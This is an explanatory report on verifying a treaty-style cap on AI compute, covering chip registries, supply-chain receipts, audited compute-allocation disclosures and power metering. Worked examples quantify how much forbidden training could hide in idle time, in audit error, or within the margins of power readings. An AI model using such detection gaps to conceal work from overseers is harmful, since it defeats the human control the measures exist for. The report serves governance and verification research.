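# Verifying a cap on AI computing power: power monitoring, chip telemetry, inspections, whistleblowers and penalties

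## What a compute cap limits and how it could be broken

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power used for artificial intelligence. States could adopt one by treaty and companies by contract. It could limit the number of specialised chips each party holds, the size of the models it trains, or the share of its computing time it spends developing more capable models. Each party will want to know whether the others are complying, so a cap needs a verifier, a state or international body that checks on the operators. Operators are the companies and state bodies that run data centres under the cap.

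A cap on computing power is an indirect way to limit what very capable AI models might do, or what people might do with them. The most direct rule would ban models with dangerous abilities. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue that tests of ability are not enough to enforce such a ban, because testers look only for the dangers they have thought of. Developers also cannot show a rival government what is inside a model, because techniques for reading its inner workings are still too weak, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore settle on computing power as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk. A verifier can also measure computing power before a dangerous model exists.

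The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for choosing computing power as the thing to limit. Leading models need enormous amounts of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The chips that supply it fill large buildings, which are easier to notice than a data set or an algorithm. Chips cannot be copied like software, so a state can withhold them. Operations per second, memory and connections between machines are all measurable. Finally, few companies own large amounts of this hardware, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

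### FLOP, FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

FLOP is short for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications of which an AI computation consists. It counts how many of them a computation takes in total. FLOP/s counts how many a machine does each second. The two are related as the length of a journey is to the speed of the car, and confusing them makes nonsense of most proposals for a cap. The total follows from the speed:

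FLOP done = number of chips × top speed of each chip in FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Chips differ in speed, so researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same amount. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A chip two and a half times as fast would count as 2.5 H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power use of a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 10 megawatts (MW), which gives a rule of thumb of about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

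Two clusters with the same FLOP/s can train a model at quite different speeds if one has slower memory or slower links between its chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss both factors but still prefer FLOP and FLOP/s as the trigger for a rule, because they consider the other measures too complicated and variable to set a clear threshold.

Training builds or changes a model. Inference runs a model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a customer's question. The same chips can do either, which causes much of the difficulty in verifying a cap. The two also overlap. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a developer has a model produce many answers and then adjusts the model according to how good they were, so a large part of the training is inference.

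### What a cap can apply to

The simplest kind of cap is on chips held. It limits how many H100-equivalents a party may own, or how many FLOP/s it may gather in one cluster, and a verifier can in principle check it by counting chips. But it restricts the ordinary use of existing models as much as the development of new ones. It also doesn't limit the total size of a computation, because a small cluster can do a large one if it runs for long enough.

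A cap on training runs addresses that problem directly by limiting the total FLOP that may go into one model. Inference stays free. In exchange the verifier has to know what the chips did over weeks or months, as well as how many there are. The parties also have to agree on what counts as one run. If a developer takes an existing model and trains it further, do the new operations add to the old ones? Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, deal with this by giving such further training, or post-training, a ceiling of its own, 10²³ FLOP. (Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task.)

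The third possibility is a cap on the share of computing time used for a given purpose. For example, a treaty might let an operator use at most 10% of its chip-hours to develop more capable models, leaving the rest for customers or safety research. AI 2040, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, includes a similar limit. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* summarises the agreement as restricting new frontier training while existing systems continue to serve users and support safety work.

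Such a cap interferes least with ordinary business but is the hardest to verify, because the verifier depends on the operator to disclose how its computing time divides by purpose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says outsiders can verify the split between training and inference now or in the near future. That seems optimistic for rival states, since the Board's own brief says that without trust and cooperative access, the hardware would first have to resist tampering. The brief also reports that expert opinion on verification built into hardware ranges from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Even a verified split between training and inference would not reveal purpose, since a training run meant for safety research may look much like one meant to produce a stronger model.

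### The thresholds proposed in 2025

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that four specify a number. These are the paper by Scher and colleagues, the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on speed or on chips |
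|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁸ |

The bans differ by a factor of 1,000, which reflects a disagreement about what a cap is for. Scher and colleagues want to stop the advance of AI roughly where it stood. They choose a low ceiling because, they reason, nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and a ceiling set too high could be disastrous. Their ceiling is below the computing power used to train some models that were already public in 2025. They estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 5 × 10²⁴ for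 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would allow a training run 250 times the size of DeepSeek-R1's, subject to a licence. The figure of 10²⁵ is less firm than it appears in the table. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as the ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, who mention it as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite.

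Each of these thresholds would permit more capable models every year if it stayed fixed, because better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computing power. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise the limit regularly and lower it whenever a model matched earlier performance with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which is a much larger intrusion than counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a falling threshold makes the verifier's job harder, because more parties can break the agreement and they can do it with smaller facilities.

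### Three ways to break a cap

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. From this they derive three tasks for a verifier, each addressing one way of cheating. The tasks follow a division in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

A party can hide existing capacity by leaving a data centre off the list when operators declare their sites and chips at the start of the agreement. It can also divert new chips between the factory and the declared site where they were due. Or an operator can keep declared chips at their recorded location but use them for work that the cap forbids.

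If the verifier can follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site, hidden capacity cannot grow, and the search for hidden chips need only cover those that somebody already owned when the agreement began. The industry's concentration also helps most with following new chips. TSMC has a near-monopoly on advanced chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

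Koopmanschap and Barten judge hidden capacity the hardest of the three problems. In the worst case the parties can halt chip production, and they can cut the power to a declared site they no longer trust, but neither step would work against a site they don't suspect exists. Yet most of the measures in the eight proposals address the misuse of declared chips. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and does not consider how the United States and China would check on each other's enforcement. The last omission is a large one because each government would be both a verifier and a possible cheat.

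### A running example: 1,000 chips out of 100,000

Suppose an operator has one declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, drawing about 100 MW. It diverts 1,000 of them, which is 1% of its chips and about 1 MW of its power. At the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give, the 1,000 chips would cost some $31 million. The agreement bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, the diverted chips together do

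1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

and the time they need to reach the ban is

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

This estimate is rough. If slow links between the chips halved utilisation, the run would take 58 days. If the developer could train in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast, it might take two weeks. In any of these cases the verifier has weeks to notice the run, but an annual inspection could come eleven months after it ended. A measure's detection probability, the chance that someone notices a violation of a given size, therefore means little unless it is given for a specific period.

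The same 1,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and 79 years to reach 10²⁷. The whole site would pass 10²⁴ in seven hours and 10²⁷ in about 290 days. A verifier can therefore concentrate on very large clusters if the cap is 10²⁷ FLOP, but must account for groups of chips a hundredth that size if it is 10²⁴. Even at the lower cap, it does not have to account for every chip, because 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. This helps explain the small exemption in the proposal by Scher and colleagues. Limits on speed apply whatever the chips are computing. At top speed, the 1,000 chips supply 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is Aguirre's threshold for licensing and ten times Miotti's.

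The operator can make the diversion in several ways, and they leave different traces.

- It can remove the chips from the declared site. An honest count then finds 99,000, and the site draws about 1 MW less than it should, unless something else has taken the chips' place.
- It can use them where they stand for forbidden training. The count is right and the power is close to normal, so only the nature of the work gives the operator away. Under a cap that allowed 10% of chip-hours for development, the change would be from 10% to 11%.
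- It can run them at a hidden site. If they came from an undeclared stock, or disappeared on the way from the factory, the declared site may be in perfect order. What remains to be found is a 1 MW load in some other building, and Koopmanschap and Barten regard a site of that size as hard to tell from ordinary commercial premises.

### Where politics stands in December 2026

No treaty that caps computing power is in force, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposal did not exist. Since then the idea of slowing down has gained support within the industry. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter does not propose a cap. *More than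 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives had signed it, and Willison (2026) named Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

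The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. It is voluntary, and its reported terms include no limit on computing power. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to work with independent auditors, develop internal controls and keep their systems from breaking into others. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and President Trump used the occasion to repeat his support for building data centres quickly. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the companies had since agreed, still voluntarily, to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027.

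The United States and China are holding talks on AI, but not on a compute cap. At a summit in Washington in September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.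 In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

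## Counting chips and chip-hours

An inspector's count of 99,000 chips at the site in the running example points to a diversion only if a record shows that there should be 100,000. Other measures are therefore of little use until the verifier has two sets of accounts. One records how many chips the operator holds and where. The other records what work the operator used its chip-hours for (a chip-hour is one chip available for one hour).

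### The balance of chips

Nuclear inspectors have relied on accounts of this kind for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons, requires plants to keep a ledger of their material and periodically compare it with what is physically there. The procedure for chips would work as follows.

1. The operator declares every chip it holds on an agreed date, with its type and location.
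2. The verifier enters each chip in a registry under its serial number.
3. When a factory ships new chips, the manufacturer reports their serial numbers and the receiving site confirms them.
4. When chips move between declared sites, the sender and the receiver both report the move.
5. When a chip fails or the operator scraps it, the operator reports the retirement and shows that the chip can no longer work.
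6. At the end of the period the verifier takes stock and compares the result with the ledger.

The comparison is a subtraction:

unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − transfers out − retirements − closing stock

Suppose the site in the example began the quarter with 92,000 chips, received 11,000, sent 2,000 to another declared site and scrapped 1,000. It should now hold 100,000. If the inspector finds 99,000, the unexplained difference is 1,000.

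The IAEA calls this quantity "material unaccounted for". In a plant that handles powders and liquids, it is almost never zero, because measurements are inexact and some material sticks to the pipes. In a plant that handles only sealed, countable items, such as fuel assemblies, it should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. Chips are countable and have serial numbers, so a chip ledger can meet the stricter standard.

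A difference still does not prove cheating. A shipment may have been on the road on the day of the count, a clerk may have entered a delivery twice, or a technician may have sent a failed board back to its maker without the paperwork. The verifier can test such explanations easily because the registry provides a list of 1,000 serial numbers to ask about.

Trusting an account because it balances is the opposite mistake, and a more dangerous one. If the operator left 1,000 chips out of its opening declaration, they are missing from both sides of the equation and the difference is zero. The difference is also zero if the operator reports scrapping chips that it kept. Two parties report each receipt and transfer, so their reports can be compared. Only the operator reports the opening stock and retirements, so those figures remain unverified until someone checks them by physical inspection or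 through location reports from the chips.

How often the verifier needs to balance its chip accounts depends on how quickly missing chips could complete a forbidden run. For plutonium, the IAEA aims to notice the loss of 8 kg of fresh material, about enough for one bomb, within a month. The comparable quantity for chips is the number that could reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP between balances. At the speed assumed in the running example, that is about 960 chips over 30 days or about 80 over a year. A verifier that balances the accounts monthly can therefore overlook a few hundred missing chips for one period without missing a whole forbidden run, while one that does so annually would have to notice the loss of 80 chips out of 100,000.

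The ledger should count physical chips by type and convert them to H100-equivalents only at the end, because the conversion is open to dispute. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. Newer chips are better at inference than their arithmetic speed suggests. Unless the agreement fixes the conversion ratios beforehand, two parties could agree on every serial number and still disagree about whether a stock of chips exceeds the cap.

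### Receipts from a narrow supply chain

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. They argue that secret data centres may be hard to find and that advances in distributed training let several sites work as one. Sites with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, so the registry may have to include quite small sites.

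Factory receipts are the strongest entries in such a ledger because so few companies can issue them. TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory in leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or yield. The high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Each type of AI chip takes a fixed amount of this memory, so a verifier could use the three makers' delivery records to calculate the maximum number of chips that a packaging plant could have finished. If a plant under-reported its output, it would have received more memory than its reported chips required. The verifier could also use ASML's sales of chipmaking machines to identify which factories are able to make the finest circuits.

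Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which the verifier tracks every AI chip through fabrication, testing and packaging until it is installed at a declared site. By default, the rules bar transfers to places outside the system, and any factory the verifier cannot track must stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be sufficient today. The system is weakest during transport, where smugglers already operate, and a thief would need fewer chips to exceed a low cap. A secret factory is a less immediate concern because leading AI chips need plants too large and complex to build covertly. Even if simpler chips one day sufficed, the plant would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

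China is a harder case. Chinese factories make AI chips for Huawei, and a treaty between the United States and China would need the same reports from them as from TSMC. The supply chain is narrow, so there are few records to collect, but a government could still refuse to hand them over.

Most AI computing power is also in new chips, which favours an account built on receipts. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of all AI computing power is less than a year old, and a registry that recorded only new deliveries would cover that share within twelve months. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts recent growth in sales lower, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the whole stock grew at that pace, the registry would cover 60%.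 Undeclared old chips would soon be a small part of the total, but 1,000 hidden chips are enough for a forbidden run, however many others exist. A cap that froze the number of chips would also freeze these proportions.

### Who owns the world's chips

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, provides the best public estimate of how much a verifier could learn before any operator declared anything. It counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that owned them, Koopmanschap and Barten report. Of the other 4.5 million, it listed 1.12 million under China. The last 3.36 million belong partly to smaller companies whose names are known and partly to owners nobody has identified. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Even 200,000 would be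 enough for 200 diversions of the size in the running example.

Epoch AI could not require companies to hand over their records. A verifier with the manufacturers' shipping records and the operators' declarations should do much better, and it could focus on the chips for which the two don't match.

Newer figures cover countries and sites, but not owners. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This suggests that an agreement between those two governments would cover most of this computing power but leave out nearly a fifth, which is in other countries. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, describes an Epoch AI list of more than 60 very large data centres that were running or under construction in July 2026, with a combined capacity of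 about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the computing power deployed worldwide. In an earlier Epoch AI count of 20.2 million chips, the facilities it had identified housed 15% of them. The two shares are not directly comparable, because the earlier one counts chips of all speeds alike and the later one includes unfinished buildings. In both cases, however, researchers could identify a chip's owner far more often than the building it was in.

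### Accounts of computing time

A perfect register of chips would still miss an operator who leaves them where they are and trains a forbidden model on them. Scher and Thiergart describe a remedy that they call "compute accounting". The operator keeps a record of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the operator then has to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation:

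unconfirmed chip-hours = chips × hours − confirmed work − confirmed idle time

The 100,000 chips in the running example supply 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or about 1% of that total, so to rule out such a run within the month, the verifier has to confirm how about 99% of the chip-hours were used. If the operator could spread the run over a year, it would take up only 0.08% of the available chip-hours, and the verifier would have to confirm more than 99.9% of them. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult overall to verify that known chips are not doing a large training run.

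In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2040 scenario, proposed a more modest version in which AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing time and independent auditors check the reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditors have to confirm that the computing power they can see is divided as reported, and that the company has no computing power they can't see. The second check is the chip balance again. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs both checks, including plans that never mention computing power, because a company could evade almost any rule by breaking it on machines that nobody monitors.

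*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a procedure in which each company logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours used, the chip type, the time window and the person or account responsible. The rest of the entry depends on the kind of work.

- For research and development, it includes the code and data sets, with links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started and to the agent that started it.
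- For customers' use of a model, it gives the model, the amount of text processed and whether that text feeds into training. It also holds the transcript, unless the customer's terms forbid the company to keep one.
- For the company's own use of its models, it adds a link to any research jobs that the model launched.
- For monitoring, where one model watches another for misuse, it links to the work under watch.

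The links matter because AI agents can start jobs themselves. An auditor who finds an odd experiment can follow the links back to the person or agent that started it.

Next the company converts all chip-hours to a common unit and estimates how much of its capacity stood idle as spares, during breakdowns or in new racks not yet in use. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that advance AI capabilities and those that don't. The company then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, conversion ratios, estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

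The published report also describes a sample of projects, perhaps 30, from the work that the company says does not advance capabilities. The company draws them at random in proportion to the computing power they use, so a project that takes a tenth of the total has a tenth of the chance at every draw, and dividing it into ten smaller projects changes nothing. Suppose research that doesn't advance capabilities takes 11% of a site's computing time, and 1 of those 11 points is really forbidden training. Treating the draws as independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 lands on it is

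1 − (10/11)³⁰ ≈ 94%

If the forbidden work were only 1% of the pool, the chance of drawing the project would be 26%. Even if it were drawn, a reader might not recognise it from a paragraph of description. And if the company had booked the training as service to customers, a sample of research projects would not contain it.

Dean and Larsen want the reports to appear where a false statement has consequences. They would begin with the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires of AI developers, and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They still expect problems from executives who lie and from employees who conspire without their leaders' knowledge. The figures could also be wrong without deliberate deception, if staff gradually come to favour labels that make the numbers look better. Dean and Larsen count on liability for the report to give chief executives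 a reason to investigate their companies from within.

### From 66% to 20%

The proposal compares two hypothetical disclosures to show what a slowdown would look like in such a report. The full breakdown is in the version on the group's blog, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

| Use of computing time | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
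| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total that advances capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

The total in the last row appears to include customer traffic that the company uses to train its models, which is 2% in the first case. Most of the computing time taken from capabilities research goes to customers, so the company could keep earning money from its chips. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to prepare a more lasting policy.

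Idle time deserves more suspicion than its small share in the table suggests. In the running example, 7 per cent of the site is 7,000 chips, seven times the number diverted. If a verifier accepts the idle figure without measuring anything, the operator could easily hide a forbidden run in the time reported as idle.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error within about 6% even under that pressure. That estimate assumes safeguards well beyond the logs and samples described above, and no company has yet built such a system. Dean and Larsen also say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

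If the 6% error is a share of all computing time, an operator that reported 20% might really be at 26%. That is still far from 66%, so the audit would easily confirm a cut on the scale of the example. But an operator could appear to meet a 15% cap while really being at 21%, and the audit would not detect the diversion in the running example, from 10% to 11%. At that site, a 6% error could hide 4.3 million chip-hours a month, enough for six training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Audited disclosures are therefore a plausible way to police a cap on the share of computing time, but they would work poorly for a low ceiling on training runs unless something else narrows the error.

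### Which work counts as capabilities research

Even with exact logs, the parties would argue about how to label the work. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could be called safety research or product development. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, as anything that improves capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. The core of this work is experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models for those ends. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give, and mainly want one that doesn't let anyone make large gains through work it excludes.

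Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a definition. Restricting the work it covers should slow progress substantially, the restriction should still do so when companies relabel or adjust their projects, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. The simplest definition that passes would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one that allows safety research and continued public use of the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than leave out real capabilities research. They are willing to ignore projects that need little computing power.

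If the line is drawn broadly, safety researchers whose work falls on the wrong side must compete for the capped share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) nevertheless gives some support to caution. It models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, committing part of that power to safety before anyone knows how well the safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. Gan also finds that taking computing time from customers for safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive. A rise in the reported safety share is therefore not evidence of a slowdown unless the capabilities share has fallen.

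The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes a narrower rule, which would specify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies would have an incentive to move resources elsewhere only once they passed a threshold. This would spare much ordinary research, but rule-makers would have to know in advance which activities are dangerous. Lifland, by contrast, argues that if a rule delays only the big training runs, companies will keep finding better algorithms in the meantime, and progress may come in a burst when the runs resume. That would be a reason to cap small experiments too, though they are harder to classify than one enormous run.

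Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers limits on inputs such as computing power easy to measure and agree to, but also fairly easy to game. Leicht would follow them with safety standards that a company must meet before it goes further, and with limits on the speed of progress itself.

Another option is a "deployment lag", which would restrict the models a company can use for AI research rather than the amount of research it does. For example, the company might be allowed to use only models that are at least six months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps on computing time to be about as good as such lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Under a lag, auditors would still face disputes over which jobs count as AI research, and they would need to know which model each of those jobs used. As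 Lifland points out, they would also have to check that the company was not doing its research with newer models that it, or a competitor, had released to customers.

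## Power monitoring

The operator supplies most entries in the accounts of computing time. The verifier can check them against electricity use, because every operation consumes energy, which the verifier can measure with its own instruments. It can get readings from the utility that supplies a building, a meter on the cable into a declared site, or a sensor on a single chip's power supply. Readings taken closer to the chip reveal more about the work but require many more sensors.

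### What a utility's records reveal

Most commercial buildings use far more electricity by day than by night, but a data centre full of busy chips draws a high and nearly constant load. Koopmanschap and Barten consider searching utility records for that pattern. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that economists have used electricity in a similar way, comparing China's energy consumption with its reported growth and suspecting that the growth figures were too high. Wasil and colleagues expect such coarse readings to catch only large violations.

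But many innocent customers also have flat loads. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and large hospitals run day and night. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match, since they are also buildings full of processors that run constantly. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, has identified 137 of them in the United States. According to the American Public Power Association, the EIA could establish the maximum demand of only 101 of these mines. Their combined maximum is 10,275 megawatts (MW), an average of about 100 MW per mine, which is the size of the declared site in the running example.

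Even the total electricity used by cryptocurrency mining is uncertain. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) put it at 0.6% to 2.3% of national electricity use, a fourfold range in a country with good statistics. The agency has also discontinued its emergency survey of miners. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed better tracking of the size of these mines as an option for the federal government.

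Ordinary data centres can also draw enough power to be mistaken for AI sites. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide could draw more than 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and that about 100 could draw more than 100 MW. Pilz and Heim thought the first figure was probably too low, because it missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. It is also out of date, because most of the AI computing power now in use is newer.

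If the 1,000 diverted chips were at a hidden site, even more buildings would match their 1 MW draw. Koopmanschap and Barten infer from Pilz and Heim's estimates that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres draw at least 1 MW. Supermarkets, hotels and cold-storage warehouses can have similar loads. Utility records can therefore shorten a list of suspicious buildings, particularly alongside satellite images, but they can't identify an AI site on their own. Getting them also requires the utility's cooperation, and they don't cover sites that generate their own electricity.

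### From megawatts to chips

At a declared site the verifier already knows who is using the power. What it wants to know is how many chips are running, which it can estimate as follows:

running chips = site power ÷ (power per chip × overhead factor)

Power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the rest of its server. The overhead factor is the site's total power divided by the power its computers use, so it accounts for cooling and power-conversion losses. Suppose each chip in the running example accounts for 0.8 kW and the overhead factor is 1.25. Each chip in use then adds 1 kW at the site meter, so a reading of 100 MW implies 100,000 chips in use.

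None of these numbers is exact. The errors below are illustrative, but they show how much each term matters.

| Term | Value | Error | Equivalent in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power | 100 MW | 0.5% | 500 |
| Power per chip | 0.8 kW | 5% | 5,000 |
| Overhead factor | 1.25 | 3% | 3,000 |
| **Estimated chips** | **100,000** | **5.9%** | **5,900** |

The last row assumes that the errors are independent, in which case they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

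√(0.5² + 5² + 3²) ≈ 5.9%

If all three errors were in the same direction, the total error would be 8.5%. The diversion of 1,000 chips is well within either margin. To detect it, the verifier would have to know the power per chip and the overhead to within a fraction of a per cent. A better meter would hardly help, since even a perfect one would leave an error of 5.8%.

An error of 5% in power per chip may be too optimistic, because a chip's consumption depends on what it is doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* The energy per operation nearly doubled depending on which numbers the chip was multiplying, and it varied by a factor of about 13 between the most and the least precise number formats. When idle, the chip drew from 63 to 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing.

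The site's load also changes for ordinary reasons. Removing the 1,000 chips lowers the reading by 1 MW. If an idle chip draws a sixth of its usual power, having 1,200 more idle chips than usual lowers the reading by the same amount. On a warm afternoon, extra cooling might raise the overhead factor from 1.25 to 1.26, which adds 0.8 MW and offsets most of that drop. Averaging over several weeks smooths out changes in weather and customer use, but it does not correct a wrong assumption about power per chip. The verifier could instead compare the site with its own past readings, which cancels constant errors, but only while the operator's mix of work stays the same. A site meter can therefore provide good evidence that no one has removed 20,000 chips, but almost no evidence that no one has removed 1,000.

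### How much work a power reading can hide

If the operator runs forbidden work on the chips without moving them, the verifier needs to know how many operations the chips performed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using power meters for this. The verifier would first reproduce samples of the declared work on computers it trusts, then check that all the declared work adds up to the total implied by the meters. That total would not depend on the company's own accounts of computing time. The paper lists predicting how much power a given piece of work should draw as an unsolved problem.

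Baker is also one of the three authors of the A100 study, which shows how loose such a total can be. It starts from a simple balance:

energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead energy

The verifier measures the left-hand side. It does not know how much each operation cost. On the A100, 16-bit operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). The verifier can't accuse an operator whose declared work might honestly have cost 2.19. If it really cost 1.10, the operator can spend the difference on something else:

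most hidden operations = (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so it is easiest to hide on a moderately busy chip. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a verifier who knows only the energy used and the declared number format can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in that format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work might use a format that runs twice as fast.

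That is an upper limit, and it assumes that every unknown works in the cheat's favour at once. To see how much of it a real operator could use, the researchers compared honest and dishonest runs that drew the same energy. The dishonest runs concealed up to 41% of the chip's capacity. The researchers also calculated how far the limit would fall if the verifier knew more.

| What the verifier knows, each row adding to the one above | Hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
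|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Energy used when it runs the declared work again itself | 0.34 |
| That hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two AI workloads measured | 0.071 |
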